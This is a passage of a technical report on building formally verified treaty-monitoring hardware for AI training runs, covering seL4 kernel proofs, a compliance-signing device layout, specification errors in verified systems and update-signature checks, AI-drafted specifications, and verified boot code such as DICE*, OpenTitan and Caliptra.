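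Refinement, a proof that the code follows its specification, does not by itself protect secrets. For example, a specification might let the kernel run either of two waiting programs first, and the C code might choose based on one bit of a secret key. The code would satisfy the specification, but a program that can observe the order would learn the bit. The seL4 researchers therefore removed such choices from the abstract specification before proving confidentiality.

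### What the security theorems guarantee

The security theorems start from a policy that lists the objects each component may read or change. *Integrity* means that a kernel call changes only objects that the policy allows the calling component to change.

*Confidentiality* means that if two runs of the machine begin identically except for data that a given component may not learn, the component observes the same thing in both. For example, if the policy gives the network driver no direct or indirect path to an AI model, the driver could not detect the whole model being replaced with zeros. An availability theorem also shows that one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources.

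These guarantees depend on the setup. According to *seL4 Proofs*, published by the seL4 Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the kernel, integrity fails if the designer gives two components that are meant to be isolated write access to each other. The confidentiality guarantee applies between *domains*, groups of components that take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule, but not between programs in the same domain. The theorems also don't cover timing, so information might leak to a component through how long its own work takes. Researchers at UNSW are still working on a proof that would cover this.

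The theorems also do not cover the programs that run on the kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous helicopter from the HACMS program, where seL4's isolation proofs showed that untrusted components could not interfere with critical ones, but not that any particular application was correct. seL4 would still isolate a treaty monitor that divides by the wrong number, but the monitor would sign a wrong result.

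### Which versions have proofs today

Each seL4 proof covers a particular version of the kernel for a particular type of processor, so knowing that a device runs seL4 is not enough to know which proofs apply. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer results announced by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proof effort.

| Version | C code matches the specification | Integrity and confidentiality |
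|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Proved | Not proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, with confidentiality completed in August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Proved in June 2026 | Not proved |
| 64-bit Arm, real-time version | In progress | Not proved |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Proved | Not proved |
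| Several cores | In progress | Not proved |

The real-time version lets designers limit a component's processor time, for example to 2 microseconds in every 10. This would stop a rule checker stuck in a loop from taking the processor time needed by the component that signs statements. The ordinary version already gives each domain fixed turns, which is less efficient but probably adequate for a device that reports once an hour. Developers used to have to fix these turns when they compiled the kernel. Proofcraft has since added and verified a way to load several schedules, so a device can have longer turns while starting up and shorter ones afterwards.

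On several cores, two parts of the kernel could run at once and change the same data. The existing multicore version of seL4 prevents this with a single lock, but UNSW researchers reported at the September 2026 seL4 Summit that the lock can add about 50% overhead to critical operations (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026). They favor a *multikernel*, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and so needs no lock. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proofs for the third quarter of 2028. Proofcraft finished the RISC-V version of the real-time proof more than a year before the roadmap's target of the third quarter of 2027.

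Whether a version of seL4 has been proved correct matters in practice. The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. In July 2026, the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw in an unverified x86 version that let a hostile virtual machine and its monitor program run their own code with the kernel's full privileges. Another flaw could crash even verified 32-bit Arm versions, because the proofs assume that the processor's cache operations work correctly.

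A single-core 64-bit RISC-V chip seems the best choice for a guarantee processor. Both security theorems apply to it, the real-time proof is furthest along there, and engineers can choose from openly published processor designs. A custom chip would still need its own version of seL4, with the proofs extended to cover that version.

### Drivers and services above the kernel

Since seL4 leaves so much out, a device needs other software on top of it. Two projects supply some of it. *Microkit* is a framework for building systems whose components and message channels are fixed when the system is built. *LionsOS*, also from UNSW, adds device drivers, networking and other services as separate components, most under 500 lines long.

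Drivers have traditionally been the most error-prone part of an operating system. Heiser reports that the Linux driver for one Ethernet controller has 4,775 lines, while the LionsOS driver for the same controller, written by a second-year student, has 569. The LionsOS driver is so short because it only moves data, and other components decide who may use the network. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports that researchers have verified a fast network driver with automated tools.

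A driver proof also needs a description of the device, and manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. At the 2026 summit, Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois described verifying an existing Ethernet driver in C with a tool called CN. His team had to model the device from Intel's datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW presented a way to derive the description from the device's circuit design instead. This requires having the design, so it would suit an open guarantee processor better than a commercial network card.

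Heiser expects the full verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. One missing piece is a link between the proofs about individual components and the specification of the seL4 kernel they run on. Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group, won a grant in March 2026 to build that link. Until it exists, auditors have to check by hand that each component's assumptions about seL4 match what seL4 guarantees.

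### Atmosphere, a verified kernel in Rust

In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a microkernel of about 6,000 lines written in Rust, whose compiler already rules out many memory errors. They proved its functional correctness with Verus. The specifications and proofs add about 20,100 lines, including 2,900 that describe what each kernel call should do. The project took less than 2.5 person-years. A modern laptop can check the proofs in under 20 seconds, so an auditor could change a line of code and quickly see whether the proofs still hold.

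Atmosphere runs on several cores, though only one core at a time can execute kernel code. It groups programs into *containers* with reserved memory and processor cores. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two untrusted containers can communicate only through a third, verified container. They can then prove that neither untrusted container affects the other except through the verified one. The start-up code and device drivers have no proofs.

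For rival states, Atmosphere's drawback is its proof tool, Verus, which translates the code and its specification into logical formulas and relies on Z3, a large automatic solver, to check them. seL4's proofs are checked by Isabelle, whose small core is easier for each side to examine or replace with its own. seL4 has also been in use for many years, so it seems the safer base for a first device. Atmosphere is still evidence that a second, independent kernel need not take decades, which would help a design that relies on devices from rival suppliers with little code in common.

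### An example layout

Consider a device that only provides evidence. Once an hour it signs a statement that the current training run is, or isn't, under an agreed limit. It runs seL4 on one core, with four trusted components and an untrusted network driver. These are the only permitted message paths:

```
network driver  -> update checker           update files
update checker  -> rule evaluator, signer   current limit
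AI chip         -> measurement              workload data
measurement     -> rule evaluator           total operations
rule evaluator  -> signer                   yes or no
signer          -> network driver           signed statement
```

The update checker accepts a new limit only if enough authorized parties have signed it. The measurement component monitors the workload and keeps the total. The rule evaluator compares the total with the limit, and only the signer holds the key. Each path between components is a page of memory that the sender can write and the receiver can only read. No component has a capability for any other path, so the integrity theorem rules out direct interference, provided the first program hands out the capabilities correctly.

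| Compromised component | What an attacker could do | What would stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network driver | Delay or discard updates and statements | The key, the totals and the workload data |
| Update checker | Set a false limit | The key and the workload data |
| Measurement | Report a false total, or leak data through the yes-or-no answers | The key and the limit |
| Rule evaluator | Give false answers, or leak the total through them | The key and the workload data |
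| Signer | Sign false statements, or leak the key | The totals and the workload data |
| seL4 itself | Anything | Nothing |

The measurement component, the rule evaluator and the signer pose the greatest risk to the inspecting party, because any of them could produce a false statement of compliance. A false limit is easier to catch, because the signer reads the limit from the same memory page as the evaluator and includes it in the statement. Both states would notice if it had changed to 10³⁰. The fixed schedule prevents the update checker from running between those two readings, so it cannot give one limit to the evaluator and another to the signer.

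The inspected party cares most about leaks. The measurement component has access to everything, but it can only output the yes-or-no answer. At one answer an hour, a compromised component could leak 8,760 bits a year, or about 1.1 kilobytes, so it would need roughly 900 million years to leak a one-terabyte model. This limit holds only if the signer sends its statements on a fixed schedule and in a format with no spare fields.

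An attacker who controlled the update checker and saw the answers could also extract information by trying one limit after another. For a finished run of less than 2⁸⁷ operations (about 1.5 × 10²⁶), seven answers would reveal the total to within a factor of two. The inspected party could see the limit changing in the statements, but it should also insist on a minimum time between updates.

Separate components may also take less effort to prove correct. Heiser notes that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so splitting one program into four equal components could in theory cut the effort to a quarter. In practice the saving would be smaller, because each component needs its own description of how it communicates with the others. The network driver needs no proof here, since it handles only signed files and statements.

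Direct memory access could undermine the whole layout, because many network cards and accelerators can write straight into a computer's memory without going through the processor. A separate circuit, the IOMMU, can restrict them, but the seL4 proofs do not cover it. The signer sends only a few hundred bytes an hour, so a simple serial connection, with the processor copying each byte, would avoid the problem on the network side. The link to the AI chip carries far more data, so designers could put a small fixed circuit there to count operations and let the measurement component read only the counts.

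## Writing the specification that the code must meet

A formal proof shows only that code matches its specification. With a proof, rival states can shift some of their debate from the code to the specification, which both sides have to read, understand and accept. Nobody can prove that the specification is the right one, because it defines what counts as correct.

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing specifications, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A specification is too weak if it permits even one program that misbehaves, and too strong if it rules out something the program ought to do. The paper's example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. Requiring only that the output be in ascending order is too weak. A function that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification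 must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Requiring the output to be identical to the input would be too strong, because the function could meet that requirement only when the input was already sorted.

### Three kinds of property

A treaty device must never report compliance falsely, must reveal nothing about the inspected party's secrets beyond the agreed output, and must never block work except under a published rule.

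The inspecting party relies on the property about false reports. For every workload W and every rule R:

```
device signs "W complied with R"   implies   W satisfies R
```

"Satisfies" is hard to define. For a compute limit, the parties would have to agree on what counts as one training run. A device that never signs anything would meet this property, so the parties should require a signed statement at fixed intervals and treat a missing one as an alarm.

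The property about secrets is a form of *noninterference*, the idea behind seL4's confidentiality theorem: changing only the secret inputs must never change anything that an outsider can observe. A treaty device cannot meet this strict version, because its yes-or-no answer depends on the secret workload. The parties can therefore compare only runs that lead to the same answers. For any secrets s1 and s2 and any public inputs p:

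```
answers(s1, p) = answers(s2, p)   implies   observed(s1, p) = observed(s2, p)
```

Here "answers" means the agreed outputs, and "observed" means everything that leaves the device, including the length and timing of each message. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, training runs of 3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ operations both get a yes, so the device must send the same bits at the same times for both. The signature could also leak information, because many signature schemes use a random number, and a malicious signer could choose that number so that the signature encodes part of a secret. A scheme that always gives the same signature for the same key and message prevents this.

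A single run cannot reveal a violation of noninterference, because an outsider who receives a normal-looking statement cannot tell whether different secrets would have produced a different one. Watching the output therefore cannot replace a proof. Noninterference also permits whatever the agreed answers reveal, so the parties still need a minimum time between changes to the limit.

The property about blocking protects the inspected party from a hidden off switch:

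```
device blocks W at time t   implies   some published rule R is in force at t
                                      and W violates R
```

The specification must define "published" as something the device can check, such as a rule having enough signatures and having entered a public log at least a week earlier. A week's notice would rule out the ten-minute policy changes that Dalrymple wants, so the parties would have to choose between them. The published rules must also cover any stop for an expired license or outdated rules; otherwise each of those stops would violate the property.

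Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider letting each bloc build the protective equipment for the other's chips. They think this could work for the tamper-proof casing but probably not for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in the license code might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

A crash also blocks work, even though no rule triggered it. The parties can cover crashes by requiring the device to approve every permitted workload within a fixed time. They also need all three properties to apply to the same code, because a device that does nothing makes no false reports and leaks nothing, and a device that approves everything never blocks work wrongly.

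### A first specification for the update check

A malicious update could break any of these properties, so the code that accepts updates needs an especially careful specification. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for their check that *k* of *n* authorized parties have signed. A shortened version looks like this:

```python
def accept(update, signatures, keys, k):
    digest = sha256(update)
    counted = set()
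    for name, sig in signatures:
        if name not in keys or name in counted:
            continue
        if verify(digest, sig, keys[name]):
            counted.add(name)
            if len(counted) >= k:
                return True
    return False
```

The variable `keys` holds the name and public key of each authorized signer. The function computes the hash of the update, skips unknown names and names it has already counted, and returns true as soon as *k* names have valid signatures on the hash.

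A first specification could be: *for k of at least 1, the function returns true exactly when at least k authorized names have a valid signature in the list.*

The code meets this specification. Throughout the loop, `counted` contains exactly the authorized names with a valid signature so far, and the function returns true when that set reaches *k* names. A proof would also require *k* to be at least 1. If *k* were 0, an empty list of signatures should be enough, but the function would return false because the loop would never run.

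### What the first specification misses

The specification counts names, not parties to the treaty. Suppose *k* is 2 and the list contains "Ministry" and "Laboratory", both with the same public key, which belongs to one state. That state can sign once, submit the signature under both names and install whatever it likes, and the code will still meet the specification.

Real update systems have had similar flaws. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, also requires a minimum number of signatures. In 2020, its reference software counted several signatures with the same key ID separately, so one key holder could meet the threshold alone, according to *Incorrect threshold signature computation in TUF* (2020), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws. Petrie and Aarne's code avoids this by skipping names it has already counted.

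A later flaw in go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, was closer to the Ministry and Laboratory case. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects security advisories, gives an example in which a new key list needs signatures from both Alice and Bob. Bob prepares a list that contains his own key twice, under IDs from two different hash functions. If Alice signs it by mistake, the software treats Bob's one key as two. GitLab's *GHSA-3633-5h82-39pq* (2022) rated the severity as low because somebody with authority over the key list must first create the faulty list. That condition would offer little protection under a treaty, where the states that write the list include the potential cheaters.

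Another problem is that the function hashes only the firmware file, so the signature does not cover a version number, device type or expiry date stored elsewhere. Someone could relabel an old, genuine update as the newest version and bring back a flaw that the parties had since fixed. Rollback protection would not help, because the device would check only the false version number.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small parameter change might need fewer signatures than a whole-system update, but this creates another vulnerability. If whole-system updates need four signatures and parameter changes need three, a group of three could label a whole-system update as a parameter change. TUF addresses such problems by having signers sign a description of each file, including its hash and size, instead of the file itself. Other signed files list the current version numbers, which stops attackers from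 reinstalling old software or combining parts of different releases.

The last gap is that the first specification describes a single call of the function, but Petrie and Aarne intend updates to be able to change the signers and the number of votes required, *k*. Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five states, and three of them sign one that cuts the list to one signer and *k* to 1. That signer can now install anything alone, even though every step met the specification. The parties need a property that covers every possible sequence of updates.

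### A corrected specification

In the corrected version, the parties sign a notice that describes the update. The device stores its current version number, its device type, the list of parties with their keys, and the number of signatures it needs for each kind of update. It also stores an *epoch*, a number that goes up by one whenever the signers or the required signature counts change.

```
accept(notice, file, signatures) is true exactly when

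  1. hash(file) = notice.file_hash
  2. notice.version > device.version  and  notice.epoch = device.epoch
  3. notice.type = device.type  and  now <= notice.expiry
  4. at least k[notice.kind] different parties on the device's list
     have a valid signature on hash(notice)
  5. sound(notice.next_parties, notice.next_keys, notice.next_k)

sound(parties, keys, k) means

  - both treaty states are on the list
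  - no two parties share a key
  - for every kind of update, k is more than half the number of
    parties and no more than all of them
```

If the device accepts an update, it stores the new version number, signers and thresholds. If it refuses, nothing changes. The property for the parties to prove is then:

> If the device leaves the factory with a sound list, its list stays sound after any sequence of files, notices and signatures. The device accepts a change only if at least as many parties as it requires at that moment have signed a notice describing exactly that change.

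The proof is by induction. The list is sound at the factory, and condition 5 ensures that an update to a device with a sound list leaves the list sound. Since a sound list has at least two parties with different keys and needs signatures from more than half of them, no single key is ever enough to authorize an update. The epoch stops anyone from reusing signatures made under an earlier list.

The specification must require the function to accept every valid update as well as reject every invalid one. If it required only that every accepted update have enough signatures, a function that refused everything would meet it, and chips that need regular license renewals would all stop working.

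Requiring signatures from more than half the parties is a political choice. With five parties, three could outvote one of the rival states. The treaty could give each rival a veto, but if license renewals go through the same check, either state could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

The property also depends on facts outside the specification. Different keys do not guarantee different owners, so one state might secretly control two parties' keys. The proof assumes that `verify` accepts only genuine signatures, which depends on the cryptographic code. The property also holds only while the checking code stays unchanged. Petrie and Aarne allow updates to change the authorization logic itself, but a proof about the old code does not apply to its replacement. The parties could put the checking code in permanent memory and give up the ability to fix it, or require every party's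 signature and a new proof before anyone replaces it.

### Errors in real specifications

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the systems with lost and duplicated network packets and disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

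They found 16 bugs but none in the protocols, the core algorithms that the proofs covered, although they spent more than eight months looking. By contrast, a one-year sample of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The bugs in the verified systems were in the parts around the proofs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in a test program could never fail, because it repeated a condition that was already true |
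| Proof tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when it did not |

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. If a client sends the same request twice, perhaps because the network was slow, the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues removed the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. The developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. A similar disagreement between rival states over what a specification guarantees could lead to an accusation of cheating.

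Each of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from a mismatch between what that code did and what the proof assumed about it. These assumptions are part of the specification in a broader sense, so treaty parties need to read them as closely as the guarantees. Nine of the bugs made servers crash or hang, which in a treaty device would violate the property about blocking. One crash came from code that a tool had generated from the proved program, because the proof did not cover how much memory the program used.

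The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. But later work suggests that specification errors are common. Goldweber and colleagues examined six real verified systems and found ten specification bugs, at least one in each. In an Amazon encryption library, the specification was so weak that a function returning a single zero byte for every message would have passed, although the library's code appeared to be correct.

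Goldweber and colleagues also found three bugs in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets blockchain computers agree even if some of them are malicious. Two were in the description of what an attacker could do, which was too strict in one respect and too loose in another. The third was a loose description of the function that supplies new blocks, which let even an honest computer send out a block that already carried a full set of approvals. The overall proof passed because the errors masked one another, and it failed once they corrected the first. A treaty device's specification would also have to describe what a cheating state can do, and a mistake there could be masked in the same way.

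### Testing a specification

Engineers can test a specification by running it. In *differential testing*, they feed the same inputs to two versions of a system and compare the results. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, a paper from Amazon, describes a rebuilt system for deciding who may access customers' data. To check that the specification matched the existing system's behavior, the engineers compared the two on 10¹⁵ samples from live use.

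A new treaty device has no such history, so the parties would have to write their own cases. Each state could separately list updates that the device should accept or refuse, then run the specification on both lists. The corrected specification above fails one useful case, in which a chip spends a year in a warehouse while the parties replace a signer. By the time someone switches the chip on, the notice that changes the signers has expired, so the chip refuses it. Every later update belongs to a newer epoch, so the chip refuses those too. The expiry date should apply only to updates that leave the signers and thresholds unchanged.

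Another method is to prove that the specification has the consequences it should. In the sorting example, Goldweber and colleagues ask a proof tool to confirm that the specification rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500], since a number is missing. With the weak specification, this proof fails, but a proof that the specification accepts the output succeeds. The researchers wrote 70 such small proofs for five simple specifications with deliberate errors. The set exposed every error, and only 21 of the proofs needed extra help, averaging 1.7 lines each.

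For the update check, the parties could try to prove that no single key is enough to install an update when *k* is 2. The first specification fails this test, with the Ministry and Laboratory list as the counterexample. They should also prove that the device accepts at least one update. If a typing error made two conditions contradict each other, the device would refuse everything, and any theorem beginning "if the device accepts an update" would be true but useless. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write the specification write these tests. Rival states are well suited to this because each has a strong motive to find the other's mistakes.

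The parties can also plant faults in the code to see whether the proof breaks. Suppose programmers add a version check to the update code, but the specification requires only that accepted updates have enough signatures. If someone deletes the version check and the proof still passes, the parties learn that the specification does not require the check. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. To recreate the fault they had found by hand, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts on one IronFleet function, 377 on another and 8,015 on a third.

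A surviving fault does not always reveal a gap. In the pseudocode above, deleting the test for names already counted makes no difference, because adding a name to a set a second time has no effect. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) planted faults in 794 programs written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. They examined 284 surviving faults by hand and found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code.

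Goldweber and colleagues' tool leaves the code unchanged, makes the specification slightly stricter, and reruns the original proof. If the proof still passes, the code does more than the specification requires, and a person has to decide whether the difference matters. The proof still passed after 61 changes, and the researchers judged only 13 of these to be false alarms. Testing the largest system took over three hours on a cluster of 21 servers.

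Catching a planted fault shows only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes. Planted faults also cannot reveal a requirement missing from both the code and the specification. For example, if nobody had thought of version numbers, the code would have no version check to delete.

### Specifications that AI systems write

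AI systems can draft specifications, but a state needs some way to judge the drafts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six AI models to write specifications for 164 small programming problems. They tested each specification against about 750 correct input-output pairs and ten wrong ones. A specification passed if an AI model could prove that it accepted every correct pair and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. The best model's specifications passed for 28% of the problems and the worst model's for 1%.

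These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications. Even with expert-written specifications, the best model could prove for only 30% of the problems that the specification accepts every correct pair. The newest models tested also date from late 2025. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives more useful feedback by scoring correctness and completeness separately, which shows the writer what to repair.

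Each state could also have its own AI system translate the treaty text into logic and compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried something similar with numerical requirements from 96 clinical trials. One model wrote a specification from the text, the same model or another wrote a program from the same text, and a proof tool checked whether the two matched. The specification and program matched 59% of the time when the same small model wrote both. With the most capable pair of models, they matched only 34% of the time and directly contradicted each other 43% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, since Maji told one model to read the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant.

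The check is useful only if the two models work independently. When Maji gave both models the same list of facts extracted from the text, the check succeeded at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases, because the models had little room to disagree. In one case in the main experiment, the second model called the first model's specification instead of working out the answer. Two states that start from one side's draft, or use the same AI model, could likewise agree on a shared mistake.

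A proof tool can compare two independent versions of the specification and look for a case in which they give different answers, such as an update that arrives at the exact second it expires. The states can then decide what should happen in that case and amend the treaty text before anyone writes the code.

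## Proving the boot and update code correct

The boot code has to prevent the device from running some other program instead of the update check, because even a well-specified check is useless if it doesn't run. Each time the device starts, a short program in permanent memory loads the next program, checks it and hands over control. That program does the same for the next one, until the monitoring firmware is running. A flaw in any of these programs can undo every proof about the code that runs after it.

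### From permanent memory to running firmware

The table lists the steps of a single boot. It combines those in OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the documentation for an open-source security chip, with those of DICE, an industry standard that gives a device an identity based on its firmware. *ROM* is memory that can't be rewritten after the chip is made. A *manifest* is a header that describes the program it comes with.

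| Step | What happens | What the code checks | What engineers have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power on | The processor starts the ROM code, and the hardware lets it run nothing else. | Nothing, because no code came before | The code is memory-safe, whatever settings the chip starts with. |
| 2. Read the manifest | The ROM code reads the next stage's address, length, version and signatures. | The addresses lie in permitted memory. | The parser stays inside the manifest and gives it only one meaning. |
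| 3. Authenticate | The ROM code hashes the next stage. | Authorized keys have signed the hash, and the version is recent enough. | The code refuses every unsigned or outdated image and accepts every valid one. |
| 4. Derive a secret | The ROM code mixes the hash with a secret unique to the device. | Nothing new | The result depends on exactly the code that will run. |
| 5. Hand over | The ROM code locks away the device secret, clears its working memory and jumps to the next stage. | Nothing new | No secret survives, and the jump leads to the image that passed the check. |
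| 6. Repeat | The second stage does the same for the monitoring firmware. | Enough treaty parties have signed. | The same properties as in steps 2 to 5 |
| 7. Start the kernel | The firmware sets up the kernel's tables and its first program. | The memory layout is the expected one. | The starting state is the one that the kernel's own proof assumes. |

Memory-safe code never reads or writes outside the memory it may use. Steps 3 and 5 can also go wrong together if the code checks an image in shared memory and later fetches it again to run it, because another component can change the image in between. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. The code can avoid it by copying the image into private memory, then checking and running that copy.

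### Why ROM code should be short

Engineers can usually repair firmware with an update, but they can't update ROM code, so a flaw there normally lasts as long as the chip. The treaty parties would then have to replace the chips or keep using a device that one side might know how to fool. The stage after the ROM is also hard to repair. Under DICE, changing it gives the device a new identity, so the manufacturer's certificate no longer applies. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, warn that issuing new certificates could mean recalling devices.

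The ROM should therefore do as little as possible. OpenTitan's ROM does minimal setup, authenticates the next stage and jumps to it. The second stage, which the manufacturer can update, handles other jobs, such as transferring the chip to a new owner. Even a minimal ROM has several parts. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification* lists modules for signature checks, boot policy, memory protection and shutdown, among others.

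Some chips allow ROM repairs. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a patch mechanism for larger processors that have OpenTitan built in, and recommends relying on it as little as possible. In a treaty device, such a mechanism would let the first code to run change after the audit. The patch loader would need as strong a proof as the ROM, and every party should probably have to sign each patch.

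### DICE*, a verified device identity

DICE stands for Device Identifier Composition Engine. The factory gives each chip a secret number that only the first code, called the engine, can read. The engine combines this secret with a hash of the next layer, L0. L0 then derives two signing keys, one for the device and one for the firmware above it, L1:

```
layer_secret = HMAC(device_secret, hash(L0))
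device_key   = KDF(layer_secret)
alias_key    = KDF(layer_secret, hash(L1))
```

HMAC and KDF are one-way functions, so L0 cannot recover the device secret from their output. Changing a single bit of L0 changes the device key, so it no longer matches the manufacturer's certificate. L0 signs a certificate that ties the alias key to the hash of L1. When L1 signs a statement with the alias key, the inspecting party can tell which firmware signed it.

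Tao and colleagues implemented the engine and L0 as DICE*. They wrote it in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and translated it into C. They proved that the code produces the correct keys and certificates and makes no memory errors. They also proved that no secret affects which instructions run or which addresses the program reads, since an attacker could otherwise learn the secret from timing differences.

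About two-thirds of the 24,774 lines of F* deal only with the format of certificates. A treaty device could avoid most of this work by using a short statement with fixed fields, but it would be incompatible with standard certificate software. The proofs did not slow the device down. On a small commercial processor, DICE* booted in about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a handwritten version, though part of the difference came from their different signature algorithms.

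DICE* still relies on 853 lines of unproved C and assembly for that processor, about four times as much code as the verified engine. One function in this code is supposed to cut off access to the device secret, and the proof assumes that it does. On this processor the function is empty, and an unproved bootloader cuts off access instead. Auditors who read only the theorem would miss this.

The theorem for the engine also has no clause about the signature on L0, so an engine that skipped the signature check could still satisfy it. This matters little for a device that only provides evidence, because an unapproved L0 would get a different device key and could not produce a statement that matches the certificate. But on a device that blocks forbidden work, an unapproved L0 could stop the blocking, so that device needs a proof that it refuses unsigned code.

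DICE also requires each stage to erase its secrets before the next one starts, because a later stage could otherwise impersonate an earlier one. Gordon and Weinhold (2025), in *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader*, proved part of this for an existing bootloader. Ordinary Rust code clears one range of memory, 53 lines of assembly clear the adjoining range, and the proof tool Verus checks that together they clear everything. The proof assumes that the assembly is correct and that the program has not copied a secret somewhere else, which a hostile engineer might make it do. Gordon and Weinhold had no earlier experience with formal proofs, so this kind of work no longer seems to need specialists.

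DICE has since gained another service, the DICE Protection Environment, which gives identities to other parts of a chip. In a March 2024 talk, Mihalcea noted that the standard for this service was still unfinished and could benefit from formal modeling.

A treaty device must also verify that it is attached to the genuine AI chip. *PA-Boot* (2022) addresses a related problem, in which someone in the supply chain replaces a processor on a multiprocessor board. In its protocol, the processors authenticate each other during boot. Proofs in Isabelle/HOL, the tool also used for seL4's proofs, show that the protocol detects replaced processors, tampering with certificates, and attackers on the connection between the processors.

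### One meaning for every message

Boot and update code has to read data that an attacker may have written, such as a manifest or an update notice. Memory errors and ambiguous encodings are both dangers. For example, if the certificates for two different versions of L1 could be encoded as the same bytes, an attacker could load the bad version and present a certificate that appears to describe the good one.

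Tao and colleagues rule this out with LowParse, a library for building parsers with proofs. A parser is *secure* in their sense if it accepts exactly one encoding of each valid message. The function that writes messages is the parser's inverse, so two different messages never produce the same bytes. EverParse, a tool built on LowParse, generates such parsers from a description of the format. For a treaty device, both states could agree on a short description of the update notice and generate the parser from it. Such a proof does not show that the values in a well-formed message are sensible, for example, that an address points to the right program.

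### When a bounded check is a full proof

*Model checking* automatically explores the possible runs of a program. A *bounded* model checker covers only runs in which each loop repeats up to a chosen number of times. It copies each loop's body that many times, turns the program into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for an input that causes an error. If the limit is ten, it misses an error that first occurs on the eleventh repetition.

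The result is a full proof if no loop can ever go past its limit. Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020), in *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*, used this to prove that the first boot code in Amazon's data centers has no memory errors. Each of the code's 98 loops had either a constant limit or one that the engineers could find by reading the code. Their tool, CBMC, confirmed that no loop could run longer.

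The proof covers every boot configuration and every possible program in the next stage. CBMC allowed every read from a hardware device to return any value, so the proof holds even if the hardware misbehaves. It assumes that the cryptographic, checksum and printing functions have no side effects. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reruns the analysis automatically whenever a developer changes the code. *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers*, a summary for the UK's 2021 research assessment, reports that more than 300,000 servers run this code.

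The proof covers only memory safety, so it would also hold for boot code that never checked a signature. Amazon's code only finds, loads and launches the next stage, as Tao and colleagues point out. Treaty designers can still make their own code suit this method by limiting how many times each loop can run. For example, if an update may carry at most 16 signatures, a tool can examine every case.

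| Work | Property | Tool | Size and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Correct keys and certificates, no memory errors, no leaks through timing | F* | 5,256 lines of C from 24,774 lines of F*; rechecking takes about 12 minutes |
| Gordon and Weinhold | Each stage clears its memory before the next one starts | Verus | 1,332 lines of Rust before the proof work, which added 742 lines of proof |
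| Cook and colleagues | No memory errors | CBMC | 783 lines of C; checking takes about 10 minutes |
| *PA-Boot* | Processors detect replacements and tampering | Isabelle/HOL | 306 lemmas and theorems in about 7,100 lines |

### What OpenTitan and Caliptra have

OpenTitan and Caliptra are natural starting points for a guarantee processor because anyone can read their firmware and circuit designs. OpenTitan is a separate security chip that already ships in Chromebooks. Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into data center processors.

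Caliptra starts in three stages. The ROM checks the manifest and the images of both later stages. A short second stage, called the first mutable code, derives an identity for the third, the runtime, which answers more than 100 kinds of command from the rest of the chip. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, count 37,000 lines of Rust in the three stages and their shared drivers, more than three times the size of seL4. A treaty device would need only a few of those commands, so its designers could remove much of the runtime. For OpenTitan, MacDonald and colleagues examined 1,300 lines of C in the second boot stage and 23,500 lines describing the top level of the chip's circuits.

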